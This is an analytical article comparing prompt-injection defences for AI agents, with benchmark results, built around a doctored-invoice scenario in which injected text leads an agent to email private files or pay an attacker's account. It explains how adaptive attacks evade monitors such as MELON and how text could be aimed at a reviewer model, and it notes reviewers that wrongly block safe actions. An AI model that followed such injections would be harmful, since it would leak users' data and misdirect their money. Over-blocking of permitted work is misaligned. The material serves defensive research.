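With no attack present, MELON raised false alarms on nine of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, or 9.28%. Zhu and colleagues argue that these weren't errors, because in each case the user had told the agent to follow outside instructions without checking them. One of the nine is almost the same as the invoice task. The user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the bill contained a request for a bank transfer to a particular account. The agent proposed the same transfer in the second run, so MELON blocked a legitimate payment.

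They are right that such a request is risky, but the user still has an unpaid bill. MELON would respond to the doctored invoice in the same way, so it would stop case (b), but it would also block the genuine invoice. It would also stop case (a), because the second run would probably email the files to the same outside address.

The result in case (b) depends on the invoice's wording of the payment details. If the invoice includes a request to pay a certain account, the second run has an instruction to follow. If it only lists the account number and the amount, the second run may produce a summary and no transfer, in which case MELON would allow the payment. A fraudster could easily use the second form, because many real invoices look that way.

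### AttriGuard: running the agent on weaker text

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the user's request and weakens the untrusted text in the second run, so its results are interpreted in the opposite way from MELON's. A tool call that appears in both runs is acceptable, and one that disappears from the second run is suspicious.

Removing the text completely would also remove information the agent needs, such as the amount to pay. He and colleagues instead use a model to rewrite it in up to three ways:

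| Rewriting | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flatten the structure | Turns code-like formats into sentences | A data record becomes "the amount is 100 and the recipient is X" |
| Change the perspective | Turns instructions into reports | "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says so |
| Weaken the reasons | Removes claims that an action is necessary | A "required" payment becomes one that the text claims is relevant |

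The default setting applies the first two. Only the second run uses the rewritten text, because small errors in rewriting could otherwise end up in real payments or emails. GPT-4.1-mini completed 61.76% of tasks when He and colleagues gave the agent only the rewritten text, compared with 70.59% when they used that text only for checking.

The quantity they would like to measure is the control effect of the text on a call c at step t:

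CEₜ(c) = log pₜ(c) − log pₜ⁽⁰⁾(c)

Here pₜ(c) is the probability that the agent proposes the call in its real context, and pₜ⁽⁰⁾(c) is the probability that it would do so if the untrusted text still supplied facts but could no longer steer it. If these were 90% and 1%, the control effect would be log 90, or about 4.5. These probabilities are usually unavailable for commercial models, so AttriGuard runs the agent once more and checks whether the call appears again.

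The second run uses the same record of past actions as the real one. If it were free to follow its own course from the beginning, the two could drift apart for harmless reasons, and honest calls would look suspicious. At each step, AttriGuard then decides whether a call has survived:

1. If the second run doesn't propose the same tool, the call fails.
2. If the second run proposes the same tool with the same arguments, apart from formatting, the call runs.
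3. If the arguments differ, a model reads the user's request and both versions of the call, and decides whether the call still serves the task.

When a call fails the check, AttriGuard returns an empty result with a warning and lets the agent continue. The agent may still finish the user's task, whereas MELON would have ended it.

He and colleagues used four static attacks to compare the defences on AgentDojo. For the adaptive tests, they gave an automated attacker up to 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attacker received information about the defence and feedback on which calls it blocked.

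| Model and defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success, static | Attack success, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no defence | 57.61% | 16.89% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, MELON | 54.35% | 0.26% | 81.97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, AttriGuard | 67.39% | 0.00% | 6.56% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | 59.78% | 15.48% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MELON | 54.35% | 10.46% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B, AttriGuard | 54.35% | 0.00% | 9.84% |

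MELON dropped from near-perfect to nearly useless, though these numbers come from the developers of a competing defence. MELON's second run lacks the user's request, so an injection that influences the agent only in combination with that request might produce no matching call and go undetected.

AttriGuard used its strongest rewriting, with all three changes, against the adaptive attacks. The successful attacks all had the same goal, to get the agent to visit a certain website. The attacker could reduce the injection to a hint that the site had more information, and the agent treated the visit as a sensible part of its research. The hint contained almost no pressure to act, so weakening it made no difference. The sample is small, but it shows that an attacker can succeed by choosing a goal that resembles the user's task.

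The extra security increased the average task time from 11 to 32 seconds with Gemini and from 14 to 41 seconds with Llama. The Llama agent also used about twice as many tokens, not counting those used by the separate rewriting and judging model.

Other designs limit the extra runs. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tests only privileged calls. It removes one piece of context at a time, and cleans a piece of untrusted text only if that piece contributes more to the call than the user's request does. *AgentSentry* (2026) describes rerunning the agent each time a tool returns a result, replacing the request, the tool's content or both.

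AttriGuard is well suited to case (a). The rewritten invoice would contain only a report that someone wants private files sent somewhere, and an agent that has to pay an invoice has little reason to act on that. The agent would not make the call in the second run, so AttriGuard would block it.

In case (b), the rewritten invoice still contains the false account number, because the rewriting is meant to preserve facts. The user asked for a payment, so the second run would probably propose the same transfer, and the check would allow it, sending the money to the attacker.

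### When a payment should depend on the invoice

None of the four papers tested these exact invoices, but the designs suggest the following results:

| Defence | Doctored invoice, private files | Doctored invoice, false account | Honest invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanGuard | Blocks the email | A model reviews the payment | A model reviews the payment |
| SIEVE | Reviews and probably blocks the email | Usually reviews the payment | Usually reviews the payment |
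| MELON | Stops the task | Stops the task if the invoice asks for payment | Stops the task if the invoice asks for payment |
| AttriGuard | Blocks the email | Probably pays | Probably pays |

The last two columns are the same, and better models wouldn't necessarily change that. Suppose two invoices are identical except that the honest one contains account A and the forged one contains account B. A reference plan made from the request contains neither account number. The second run in both MELON and AttriGuard would propose paying A for the honest invoice and B for the forged one, matching the real run each time. Unless something else about account B looks wrong, each defence has to treat both payments alike.

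These defences test whether the untrusted text influenced the call. That works well for private files, because an invoice should have no influence on whether the agent emails them. But an invoice is supposed to determine how much the agent pays and to whom, so its influence on the payment isn't evidence of an attack. Kim and colleagues' comparison has the same problem, since the choice of account should depend more on the invoice than on the request.

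The researchers all ran into this problem but classified it differently. Gong and Deng list it as a limitation, while Zhu and colleagues count the blocked bill as a correct warning. In the AttriGuard paper, He and colleagues exclude tasks in which the user lets untrusted content fully determine an action or a critical argument. They removed 62 of 944 AgentDojo attack cases, either for this reason or for one other. AttriGuard's 0% result therefore doesn't cover requests to pay whatever account an invoice gives.

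Their exclusion covers only choices that the user left to the untrusted text. Suppose a user asks the agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob if it isn't. The page's language legitimately determines the recipient, so an attacker who controls the page can choose either one. An email to Carol would still count as an attack, because the user never made her a possible recipient. A reference plan could list both permitted emails in advance, but it couldn't list the permitted values for an account number that the user has never seen.

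MELON's strictness is reasonable for a single large transfer, since a delayed payment does less harm than a stolen one, but an accounts department that handles invoices all day would soon turn the check off. He et al. suggest asking the user to confirm suspicious calls instead of blocking them. This would help with MELON's false alarms, but not with case (b), where AttriGuard would raise no alarm.

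A check can tell the two invoices apart only with evidence from elsewhere, such as the proof of sender that ROPE uses. SIEVE's source score could include similar evidence, but Liang and colleagues kept the score fixed in their tests and gave it only a tenth of the total weight.

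## Can a second model judge whether a plan serves the user?

PlanGuard and SIEVE have a model review a tool call only when a comparison with the expected plan leaves the call in doubt. Other systems skip the comparison and have a model judge whether each call, or the whole plan, serves the user's request. Such a reviewer can accept a sensible step that nobody predicted, which a fixed list can't do. But the reviewer is also a language model, so an attacker may be able to mislead it too.

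The results depend heavily on what the developer lets the reviewer read. A reviewer that never reads the attacker's text is hard to manipulate, but it may lack the information needed to judge the tool call. The developer must also decide whether the reviewer should use the same model as the planner, which risks repeating the planner's mistakes, or a different one. The system needs a way to handle rejections, such as ending the task, asking the user or telling the agent what to change.

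### Google's reviewer in Chrome

Google uses a second model to check actions in Chrome, where Gemini can carry out tasks on websites. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls this second model the User Alignment Critic. A planning model reads the web page and chooses the next action, such as adding a T-shirt to a shopping cart. The Critic, which is built with Gemini, checks whether the action serves the user's stated goal and approves or rejects it before the browser carries it out.

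The Critic receives only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content. Parker credits the dual-model pattern and CaMeL as partial inspiration. CaMeL's planning model never reads untrusted text, whereas Chrome's planner reads the page and can adapt to it, and Google isolates only the Critic.

After a rejection, the Critic sends feedback to the planner, which tries a new plan. If the planner keeps failing, it can return control to the user. A variant of the Critic also decides whether a new website is relevant to the task before the agent can visit it.

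Parker argues that this design prevents web content from poisoning the Critic directly. The content may still influence the Critic indirectly, because the planner has read the page and chooses the details of the action. Google's posts don't specify what the metadata includes. If it includes the text of a message the agent is about to send, an attacker could try to get words meant for the Critic into that message. If it omits the text, the Critic can't detect private data in the message.

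Google has published very little about how well the Critic works. Parker reports that Google runs automated attacks on the agent and uses the attack success rate to check each change, but gives no rate. In *Future Mode Part 2*, an August 2026 update, Berschadski (2026) claims that the Critic "vetoes the action instantly" if an injection tries to hijack the agent. Neither post reports how many attacks the Critic stops, how many legitimate actions it rejects or how often users have to take over. The design is sensible, but outsiders cannot measure its benefit without these figures. Google offers up to $20,000 to researchers who demonstrate a breach of the agent's security boundaries, which should expose some flaws.

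If the doctored invoice led the agent to email private files to a stranger, the Critic would probably reject the email, since the user asked only for a payment. It would probably approve a transfer to the false account, because the user asked for a transfer and the metadata contains no genuine account number to compare it with. Chrome's agent also asks for the user's approval before a financial transaction, so the fraud would then succeed only if the user missed the wrong number.

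### Reviewing the whole plan

Safiron, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, reviews a complete plan before the agent runs any of it. It labels the plan safe or risky, names the type of risk and explains its decision.

A reviewer like this needs many examples of risky plans to train on, and real ones are rare, so Huang and colleagues built AuraGen to generate them. According to *DRAFT* (2026), AuraGen produces harmless plans, inserts risks of a chosen type and difficulty, and then uses an automated scoring model to remove poor examples. *TRACE* (2026) reports that Safiron's test set, Pre-Exec Bench, also controls the type and difficulty of each risk. Researchers can therefore see which kinds of risk a reviewer misses, not just its average score.

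Risks that a program inserts may not look much like real attacks, and Safiron has done poorly in tests by other researchers. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that its accuracy averaged 56.4% on three collections of complete agent runs and 65.3% on two collections of individual steps. On two of the collections of complete runs, its accuracy was below 54%, not much better than random guessing.

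Those scores probably understate how well Safiron does its own job. AuraGen's labels apply to whole plans and its examples don't model tool results step by step, so both kinds of test were unfamiliar to Safiron. Zheng and colleagues were also promoting a competing reviewer. Still, a developer protecting an agent that chooses one step at a time would have little reason to pick Safiron.

A review of the whole plan also comes too early to catch the false account number, because the agent hasn't opened the invoice yet.

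### Reviewing each step

*The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that checks whether each instruction contributes to something the user wants, instead of whether it looks harmful. A model first lists the tasks in the user's request. It then extracts every instruction, including implied ones, from the agent's messages and tool results, and treats each proposed tool call as an instruction too.

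Let U be the set of the user's tasks, and let c(e, u) be a score from 0 to 1 for how much instruction e contributes to task u. Task Shield treats the instruction as misaligned if

Σ c(e, u) = 0, summed over every u in U

The scores allow for steps that help only indirectly, such as looking up a dentist's phone number before booking an appointment. The rule is lenient, since a call with a total score of 0.1 would still run.

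Task Shield blocks a misaligned tool call and sends the agent feedback, which identifies the problem, explains the risk and repeats the user's tasks. The agent can then try again. If the misaligned instruction is in a tool result, the agent still receives the original text, along with a warning.

Jia and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o as both the agent and the reviewer. Under the strongest of three static attacks, the attack success rate fell from 47.69% to 2.07%, and the share of user tasks completed rose from 50.08% to 69.79%. Attacks on banking tasks still succeeded 6.25% of the time, compared with at most 1.43% in the other three environments. Jia and colleagues ran each case only once, but the overall improvement is too large to be due to chance.

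The reviewer reads the conversation history, including tool results, because some requests make no sense without them. If a user asks the agent to complete a to-do list, the list determines which actions serve the user. An item that an attacker added to the list would look as legitimate as the others.

AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's open-source security software for agents, also reads the agent's reasoning. It uses a larger model to look for signs that the agent has abandoned the user's goal. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes the check as experimental and gives the example of a travel-planning agent that reads a poisoned review site and starts to summarise the user's chat history instead of planning a trip. AlignmentCheck would stop the agent at that point, before it proposed the call that sends the summary to the attacker.

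In Meta's own tests, AlignmentCheck caught more than 80% of attacks, with a false-positive rate below 4%. Reasoning that reveals a new goal is good evidence of an attack, but innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence of safety because, as with PlanGuard's verifier, the agent wrote it after reading the attacker's text.

#### Reviewers that block too much or too little

Task Shield and AlignmentCheck rely on prompting a general-purpose model. Zheng and colleagues instead trained a small model, StepGuard, to review tool calls. They were responding to a problem with existing reviewers, which tend to be either far too strict or far too permissive. They compared three trained reviewers (AgentDoG, ShieldAgent and TS-Guard) with an ordinary small model, Qwen3-4B:

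| Reviewer | Safe cases wrongly rejected | Unsafe cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG | 73.5% | 1.2% |
| ShieldAgent | 57.7% | 3.6% |
| TS-Guard | 5.6% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.1% | 77.8% |

If AgentDoG had the same error rate on every call and its errors were independent, a benign task with four calls would pass without a false alarm about once in 200 attempts.

A reviewer can learn to distrust a tool instead of a particular use of it. Zheng and colleagues therefore generated groups of training examples that share the same history up to a critical decision. In one example the agent then takes an unsafe action, while in others it refuses or finds a safe way to continue. Another example uses the same tools for a harmless task.

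They trained StepGuard on 3,000 such examples and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. During reinforcement learning, they gave more weight to whichever kind of action, safe or unsafe, StepGuard was getting wrong more often. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this weighting raised the share of tasks that agents completed by 5.4 percentage points on AgentDojo, to 90.7%, and by 6.7 points on AgentDyn, to 66.7%. The share of attacks that succeeded rose by only 0.3 points on each.

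With StepGuard, attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time on AgentDojo and 9.3% on AgentDyn, where the agent has to follow some outside instructions. Averaged over the two benchmarks, StepGuard cut attack success by 77.3% compared with an unprotected agent and lowered utility by 2.8 percentage points.

StepGuard wrongly rejected 21.6% of safe cases in tests on recorded examples, but it hardly reduced the number of tasks that agents completed. A reviewer's accuracy on recorded examples is therefore a poor guide to how much it will interfere with real work. Zheng and colleagues did not test StepGuard against attackers who adapted to it.

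### Telling the agent what to change

A bare refusal can stop the user's task along with the attack. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested existing reviewers by putting their verdicts into the agent's context. The reviewers detected 58.57% of attacks on average. They blocked fewer than 37.26% of the attacks they detected, and the agent completed the user's original task in less than 2.31% of cases. Telling an agent that its plan is unsafe evidently doesn't guarantee that it will drop the unsafe part and keep the rest.

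Their June 2026 system, TRIAD, has a reviewer called Tri-Guard that chooses among three responses. "Proceed" lets the call run. "Refuse" ends the task and is meant for requests that are themselves harmful. "Update" sends the agent an explanation of the problem so it can revise its plan, which Tri-Guard then checks again. The system allows up to three such attempts per step. For the doctored invoice, the feedback could be to leave out the email with private files and go on with the payment.

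To train Tri-Guard, Sun and colleagues collected 5,288 agent tasks, some harmless, some with injections and some harmful from the start. They had agents carry out the tasks and labelled each run by the tools the agent called. They labelled a run "update" if an injection had hijacked a legitimate task. GPT-5.4 then wrote feedback for each run, and the researchers discarded any feedback that ended in the wrong decision. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, on the remaining examples.

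They tested TRIAD on Agent Security Bench by pairing 51 user tasks with 40 attacker instructions. These are the results for indirect injection, averaged over four agent models:

| Reviewer | Attack success | User's task completed | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.95% | 41.53% | 3.59% |
| Qwen3.5-9B without the training | 5.40% | 26.53% | 53.20% |
| Tri-Guard | 7.80% | 72.68% | 16.09% |

The training made the reviewer slightly worse at stopping attacks but far better at helping the agent complete the user's task. The feedback loop alone doesn't achieve this. When Sun and colleagues put Safiron into the same loop, with Qwen3-32B as the agent, attacks succeeded 61.08% of the time and the agent completed 8.06% of its tasks. With Tri-Guard, attacks on the same agent succeeded 6.05% of the time and it completed 61.59% of its tasks.

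In the tests of indirect injection, Tri-Guard triggered 567 revisions. One further attempt was enough to reach a final decision in 88.9% of cases, and 3.7% reached the revision limit.

The attacks were easy to recognise, however. Sun and colleagues used two fixed templates, each a blunt order to abandon the task and use the attacker's tool. They checked that the benchmark's tasks and tools weren't in Tri-Guard's training data, but they didn't check for the wording of the attacks, and some of that data used InjecAgent's attack templates. Every attack also called for a separate tool, so the tests didn't cover attacks that change only a detail, such as the account number, in a call the user wanted.

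Tri-Guard reads the agent's full history, including the injected text. A more careful attacker could aim part of that text at the reviewer, for example by presenting the theft of files as a check the supplier requires.

Feedback also gives a compromised agent another chance to get an unsafe call approved. Girrens and Wang's SPA refuses after one rejected plan for this reason. If a reviewer wrongly approves 8% of malicious calls, its errors are independent and the agent keeps proposing malicious calls, an attacker with three chances would succeed about 22% of the time. In practice, the feedback might lead the agent to give up the attack, as it usually did in these tests, or help it find a version that passes. Tests with fixed attacks can't measure how often an attacker could get the agent to find such a version.

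### Do the planner and its reviewer make the same mistakes?

A second model helps only if it catches attacks that fooled the first. The chance that an attack gets past both is

P(both fail) = P(planner fails) × P(reviewer fails, given that the planner failed)

Suppose 10% of injections change the planner's plan and the reviewer misses 10% of injections. If their errors are independent, only 1% of injections get through. If the reviewer misses exactly the injections that change the plan, 10% still get through, the same as with no review.

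*PlanFlip* attributes such shared errors to using the same model for both jobs, and proposes two defences. In the goal check, the planner's own model scores how well each step matches the user's goal, and the system flags the plan if the average score is below 0.4. In the comparison, a model from another family writes its own plan from the goal, without seeing the attacker's text. The system flags the original plan if the distance between the two, measured by the preprint's StepShift metric, exceeds 0.4.

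The preprint also tests self-critique, in which a model reviews its own plan. The table shows the share of attacked plans that each method flagged, from the lowest to the highest of the four attack classes:

| Model that wrote the plan | Self-critique | Goal check | Comparison with another model's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.00–0.10 | 0.12–0.75 | 0.43–0.89 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.30–1.00 | 0.02–0.23 | 0.80–1.00 |
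| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

These results contradict some of the preprint's claims. Its text says that self-critique detected nothing on either GPT-4o or Llama-3.3-70B, but Llama caught every case of goal substitution in its own plans. The text also says that the comparison had detection rates of 0.71 or higher on GPT-4o, but 0.71 was the lowest rate for the two defences combined. The rate for the comparison alone was as low as 0.43.

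#### The missing false-alarm rate

The comparison flagged every plan from DeepSeek-R1 in all four attack classes, but this doesn't show that it detected an attack, because the attacks had not changed any of the plans. If the plans were sound, every flag was a false alarm. The plans may instead have been empty, which would explain both why they never varied and why they were flagged, since an empty plan differs completely from any reference plan.

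*PlanFlip* gives no false-alarm rate for either defence on unattacked plans. The comparison's rate could be very high, because two good plans for the same task can have quite different steps. Even without an attack, the average distance between plans was 0.54 for OpenAI's o1 on the financial report and 0.45 for GPT-5 on the coding task, both above the threshold of 0.4. Plans from two different models would probably differ even more. The comparison's high detection rates mean little until someone measures its false-alarm rate.

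The threshold could also let obvious attacks through. Suppose the reference plan matches the four legitimate steps of the invoice plan. Adding one step that emails private files gives a distance of 1/5, or 0.2. Adding two steps, one to find the files and one to send them, gives 2/6, or about 0.33. The system would flag neither. The goal check has a similar weakness because it averages the scores for each step. Four legitimate steps with scores of 0.9 and a malicious one with a score of 0 average 0.72, so the plan would pass easily.

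#### Little effect on attack success

In a separate test, adding both defences to a system that already had a critic lowered the attack success rate from 0.69 to 0.62 for Qwen-Plus and from 0.68 to 0.55 for GPT-5. The rate stayed at 0.04 for GPT-4o. Qwen-Plus had only 32 attacked runs in each setup, so that drop is about two runs.

That is a surprisingly small effect for defences that together flagged between 78% and 100% of Qwen-Plus's attacked plans in the main tests. This is probably because *PlanFlip* measures success by the critic's verdict, and a flag from another defence may not change that verdict or stop the plan. The results don't show how many bad plans the defences prevented from running, which a developer would need to know.

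The preprint also claims that its two defences together beat every simpler method in 15 of 16 comparisons, but its table shows this in only 11, including the four DeepSeek-R1 results.

#### A different model or a clean input?

*PlanFlip* concludes that security requires using models from different families, but its comparison changes two things at once: the reference plan comes from another model, and that model never reads the injection. A fair test would also have the original model write a reference plan from the goal alone. If that plan worked equally well, the benefit would come from withholding the attacker's text rather than from using a different model.

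Other results suggest that using the same model as agent and reviewer is less of a problem than *PlanFlip* implies. Task Shield used GPT-4o to review GPT-4o and stopped most of AgentDojo's static attacks. PlanGuard also used one model throughout and stopped every attack in InjecAgent, though that benchmark tests only unwanted tools. Judging whether one specific call serves the user may be easier than finding what is wrong with a whole plan.

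A reviewer from another model family is still a reasonable precaution. *PlanFlip* cites earlier findings that models with similar training tend to make the same errors. An attacker who has tuned a text to one model may also have to start again with another. But a different model would be no better at spotting the false account number, because it doesn't have the supplier's real one either.

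## What happens when the plan has to change midway?

Keeping outside text away from a planner or a reviewer also keeps out instructions that the user would want the agent to follow. For example, if a user asks an agent to set up a software project, the setup steps are in the project's documentation, which an outsider wrote. The agent can't list those steps before it reads the documentation, and it can't do the job if it ignores them.

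A plan that looks complete can still be missing a step. Suppose the agent tries to pay the supplier's invoice, and the bank replies that payments over $500 need verification and that it has emailed the user a one-time code. The agent now has to search the inbox again, read the code and confirm the payment, but the plan didn't include any of those calls.

An attacker might want a very similar change of plan. For example, text in the doctored invoice could lead the agent to forward the bank's code to a stranger. In both cases, the agent adds steps after reading an outsider's text, so a check that only detects a change of plan can't distinguish them.

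*VIGIL*, by Lin, Zhou and colleagues, describes this as a dilemma because fixed protections cut off the feedback an agent needs to adapt. It proposes letting the agent consider possible next steps freely and verifying them before it commits. Two other systems, DRIFT and ActGuard, also allow changes to the plan but check them.

### AgentDyn: tasks that nobody can plan in advance

AgentDojo rarely tests this problem. Li and colleagues counted only six of its 97 tasks that require the agent to change its plan.

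Every task in the AgentDyn benchmark requires the agent to change its plan. The benchmark has 60 user tasks in three settings: online shopping, managing code on GitHub, and daily life, which includes email, downloads and bills. Each setting pairs its 20 tasks with nine or ten attacker goals, for 560 cases in total. A run averages 7.1 steps and gives the agent about 33 tools, compared with about 3.5 steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo.

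The outside instructions resemble those people deal with every day. A shop asks for a one-time code at checkout, or a website form triggers an email with an invoice attached. In one GitHub task, an attempt to upload code fails, and the error message includes suggestions to either download the latest version first or overwrite it by force. The agent has to respond to the message, and overwriting could destroy someone's work.

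Li and colleagues also put the injections in more realistic places. In AgentDojo, an injection can appear in the main text of a personal website, although the site's owner would have no reason to put it there. In AgentDyn, the injection is in an advertisement on the page, where an outsider could buy space. An agent or a check could therefore use a text's position to help judge whether to trust it.

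*AutoDojo* (2026), another benchmark for these defences, classifies AgentDyn's tasks by how much the user's request leaves unspecified. Twelve leave actions open, 30 leave arguments open, and 18 are fully specified. Even a fully specified task can require an unplanned step, such as when a bank asks for a code.

These are the results for two of the models that Li and colleagues tested:

| Defence | GPT-4o: tasks completed, no attack | GPT-4o: attack success | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks completed, no attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: attack success |
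|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |
| ProtectAI's detector | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% | 11.7% | 1.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 27.2% | 58.3% | 14.5% |

Most of the low attack success rates come with very low utility, because an agent that stops at the first outside instruction rarely gets far enough to complete the user's task or the attacker's.

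Li and colleagues attribute CaMeL's score of zero to the way it turns the request into a fixed program before it reads anything. This probably explains most of the result, but a zero is still surprising when 18 of the requests are fully specified. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its tests on AgentDyn because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each setting, so unsuitable policies might account for some of the failures.

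Progent can update its rules during a task, but Li and colleagues found that it had trouble choosing the right permissions when there were many tools. Its mistakes accumulated over a long run until it had blocked almost every useful tool.

The tests also put any defence that relies on the user at a disadvantage. Agents often stopped to ask for confirmation when they met an unexpected step, so Li and colleagues told them to complete every task without asking. A real user could have approved some of those steps.

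Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, completed 70.7% of the attacked tasks with no defence, and the standard attack succeeded 0.9% of the time. GPT-4o with DRIFT had about the same attack success rate but completed only 27.1% of the attacked tasks. Li and colleagues suspect that newer models have trained on this attack's template, which would make their attack success rates misleadingly low. When they wrote attacks specifically for AgentDyn's scenarios, the attacks succeeded 3.0% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5. They acknowledge that AgentDyn's attacks are weak against current models and consider the benchmark mainly a test of utility.

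### DRIFT: an initial plan that can grow

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a plan but lets the agent depart from it. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a planning model lists, in order, the fewest tools the task should need. For each call, it also writes a checklist of the values the arguments should have and the earlier results they depend on. If the user asks for a flight from Paris to London, the checklist can catch a call that uses the right tool but books a flight to New York.

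When the agent proposes a call that departs from the plan, the response depends on what the tool can do:

| Type of tool | Example | Response to an unplanned call |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Opening the inbox | Allow it |
| Write | Changing the user's account details | A model judges whether it serves the request |
| Execute | Sending an email to someone | A model judges whether it serves the request |

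If the model approves the call, DRIFT adds it to the plan and the checklist. Otherwise it asks the user, which counted as a refusal in the tests.

In the invoice example, DRIFT would automatically allow the second inbox search for the bank's code. The model would probably also approve the call that confirms the payment, since the user asked for a payment. It would probably reject a call that forwards the code to a stranger, because the user didn't ask for that.

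Allowing every read is sensible in most cases, but the agent may load private files into its context, and a later call could leak them. A tool that fetches web pages can also send data out in the URL it requests.

A third component checks each tool result for instructions that conflict with the user's request. An ordinary program then masks those instructions before the result enters the agent's memory. Masking them protects later steps, including the model's decisions about unplanned calls, and can also stop attacks that need no tool call, such as an instruction to recommend a certain hotel.

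DRIFT's developers measured what each component contributed on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent:

| Components in use | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.55% | 48.27% | 30.67% |
| Fixed plan and checklist | 43.22% | 36.17% | 2.14% |
| Plan that can change | 58.48% | 45.82% | 5.41% |
| Plan that can change, with masking | 57.29% | 50.93% | 1.35% |
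| Masking alone | 61.49% | 50.09% | 8.96% |

Letting the plan change recovered about three quarters of the utility that the fixed plan had lost, but more than doubled the attack success rate. The masking then reduced that rate below the fixed plan's, with little further loss of utility. DRIFT used almost three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

Task length explains much of the difference in success rate between fixed and changing plans. Li and colleagues found that both performed about equally well on runs of one or two steps. From three steps on, the fixed plan's success rate fell sharply, while the changing plan's stayed stable. AgentDojo's tasks are short enough to hide much of this weakness in fixed plans.

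GPT-4o still completed only 56% as many AgentDyn tasks with DRIFT as without it. The AgentDyn paper attributes the drop to DRIFT's dependence on its initial plan. Three of AgentDyn's researchers also built DRIFT and PIGuard, so they had little reason to make either look worse than it was.

DRIFT would probably send the payment to the false account number on the invoice. The checklist can require the number to come from the invoice, and the false number does. The number also isn't an instruction that conflicts with the request, so DRIFT would have nothing to mask.

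### ActGuard: predicting one step ahead

In *ActGuard*, from September 2026, Wang and colleagues do without an initial plan. Each time the agent proposes a call, it also predicts which tools it might need next:

(aₜ, Fₜ₊₁) ~ π(· | q, Hₜ)

Here π is the agent's model, q the user's request, Hₜ the history so far and aₜ the proposed call. Fₜ₊₁ is a set of one to three tool names for the next step. The agent doesn't predict arguments, because they usually depend on a result it hasn't seen yet.

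A call to a tool outside the predicted set can still run, but it gets a different kind of inspection from a call to a tool inside the set.

For the inspection, software divides the earlier tool results into passages of 80 to 180 characters and merges nearly identical ones. It then retrieves the five passages closest in meaning to the proposed call or its arguments.

#### Which passage caused an unexpected call?

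If the agent chose an unexpected tool, ActGuard estimates how much each retrieved passage contributed to that choice. Let f be the tool the agent chose and g the most probable tool in the predicted set. The advantage of f over g, given a history H, is

m(H) = (1/|f|) log P(f | q, H) − (1/|g|) log P(g | q, H)

where |f| and |g| are the numbers of tokens in the two names. Dividing by them allows a fair comparison between long and short names. The score for a passage s is the advantage that disappears when ActGuard masks it:

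Δ(s) = m(Hₜ) − m(Hₜ without s)

Suppose each tool name is one token long. When the history includes a certain sentence from the invoice, the probability of sending an email is 60% and the probability of making a transfer is 20%. Without that sentence, the probabilities are 5% and 70%. The sentence's score is log(0.60/0.05) − log(0.20/0.70), or about 3.7. Any passage that scores above zero goes to a verifier, which is another language model.

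Including the expected tool makes the score more sensitive, because masking an injection often makes that tool more likely again. In tests with five scoring models, this version found more of the injected passages than a score based only on the chosen tool.

The probabilities come from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, not the agent's own model. Larger scoring models didn't reliably do better. Still, a passage that strongly influences the small model may not be the one that influenced the agent.

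#### Where did the arguments come from?

When the agent chooses a tool in the predicted set, ActGuard instead looks for the source of the tool's arguments, such as the web page that contained an address or the email that contained a command. It sends up to five matching passages to the verifier without calculating a score.

The verifier reads the user's request, the proposed call, the earlier tool results and the selected passages, along with the passages on either side of them. If it finds no injection, the call runs. Otherwise, ActGuard masks only the passages the verifier confirmed as malicious. The agent then proposes a new call, which goes through the same checks. ActGuard allows two repairs per call.

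The bank's message about the one-time code causes the agent to search the inbox, so it could score as high as an attack. ActGuard relies on the verifier to tell the two apart, and Wang and colleagues instruct the verifier to accept normal steps that the user's task needs.

That instruction also lets the false account number through. In case (b), ActGuard could trace the payee to the right sentence in the invoice. But the verifier's instructions include an example where the user asks to pay a bill, the text supplies the account, and the correct answer is that the text is harmless.

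#### How well ActGuard did

Wang and colleagues compared ActGuard with other defences on AgentDyn, using three models:

| Model | Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 46.7% | 35.4% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | DRIFT | 18.3% | 19.1% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | ActGuard | 48.3% | 47.5% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 5.0% | 7.7% | 14.1% |
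| Gemini 2.5 Flash | DRIFT | 18.3% | 12.3% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ActGuard | 26.7% | 26.1% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | None | 70.0% | 67.7% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DRIFT | 33.9% | 35.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | ActGuard | 60.0% | 57.5% | 0.0% |

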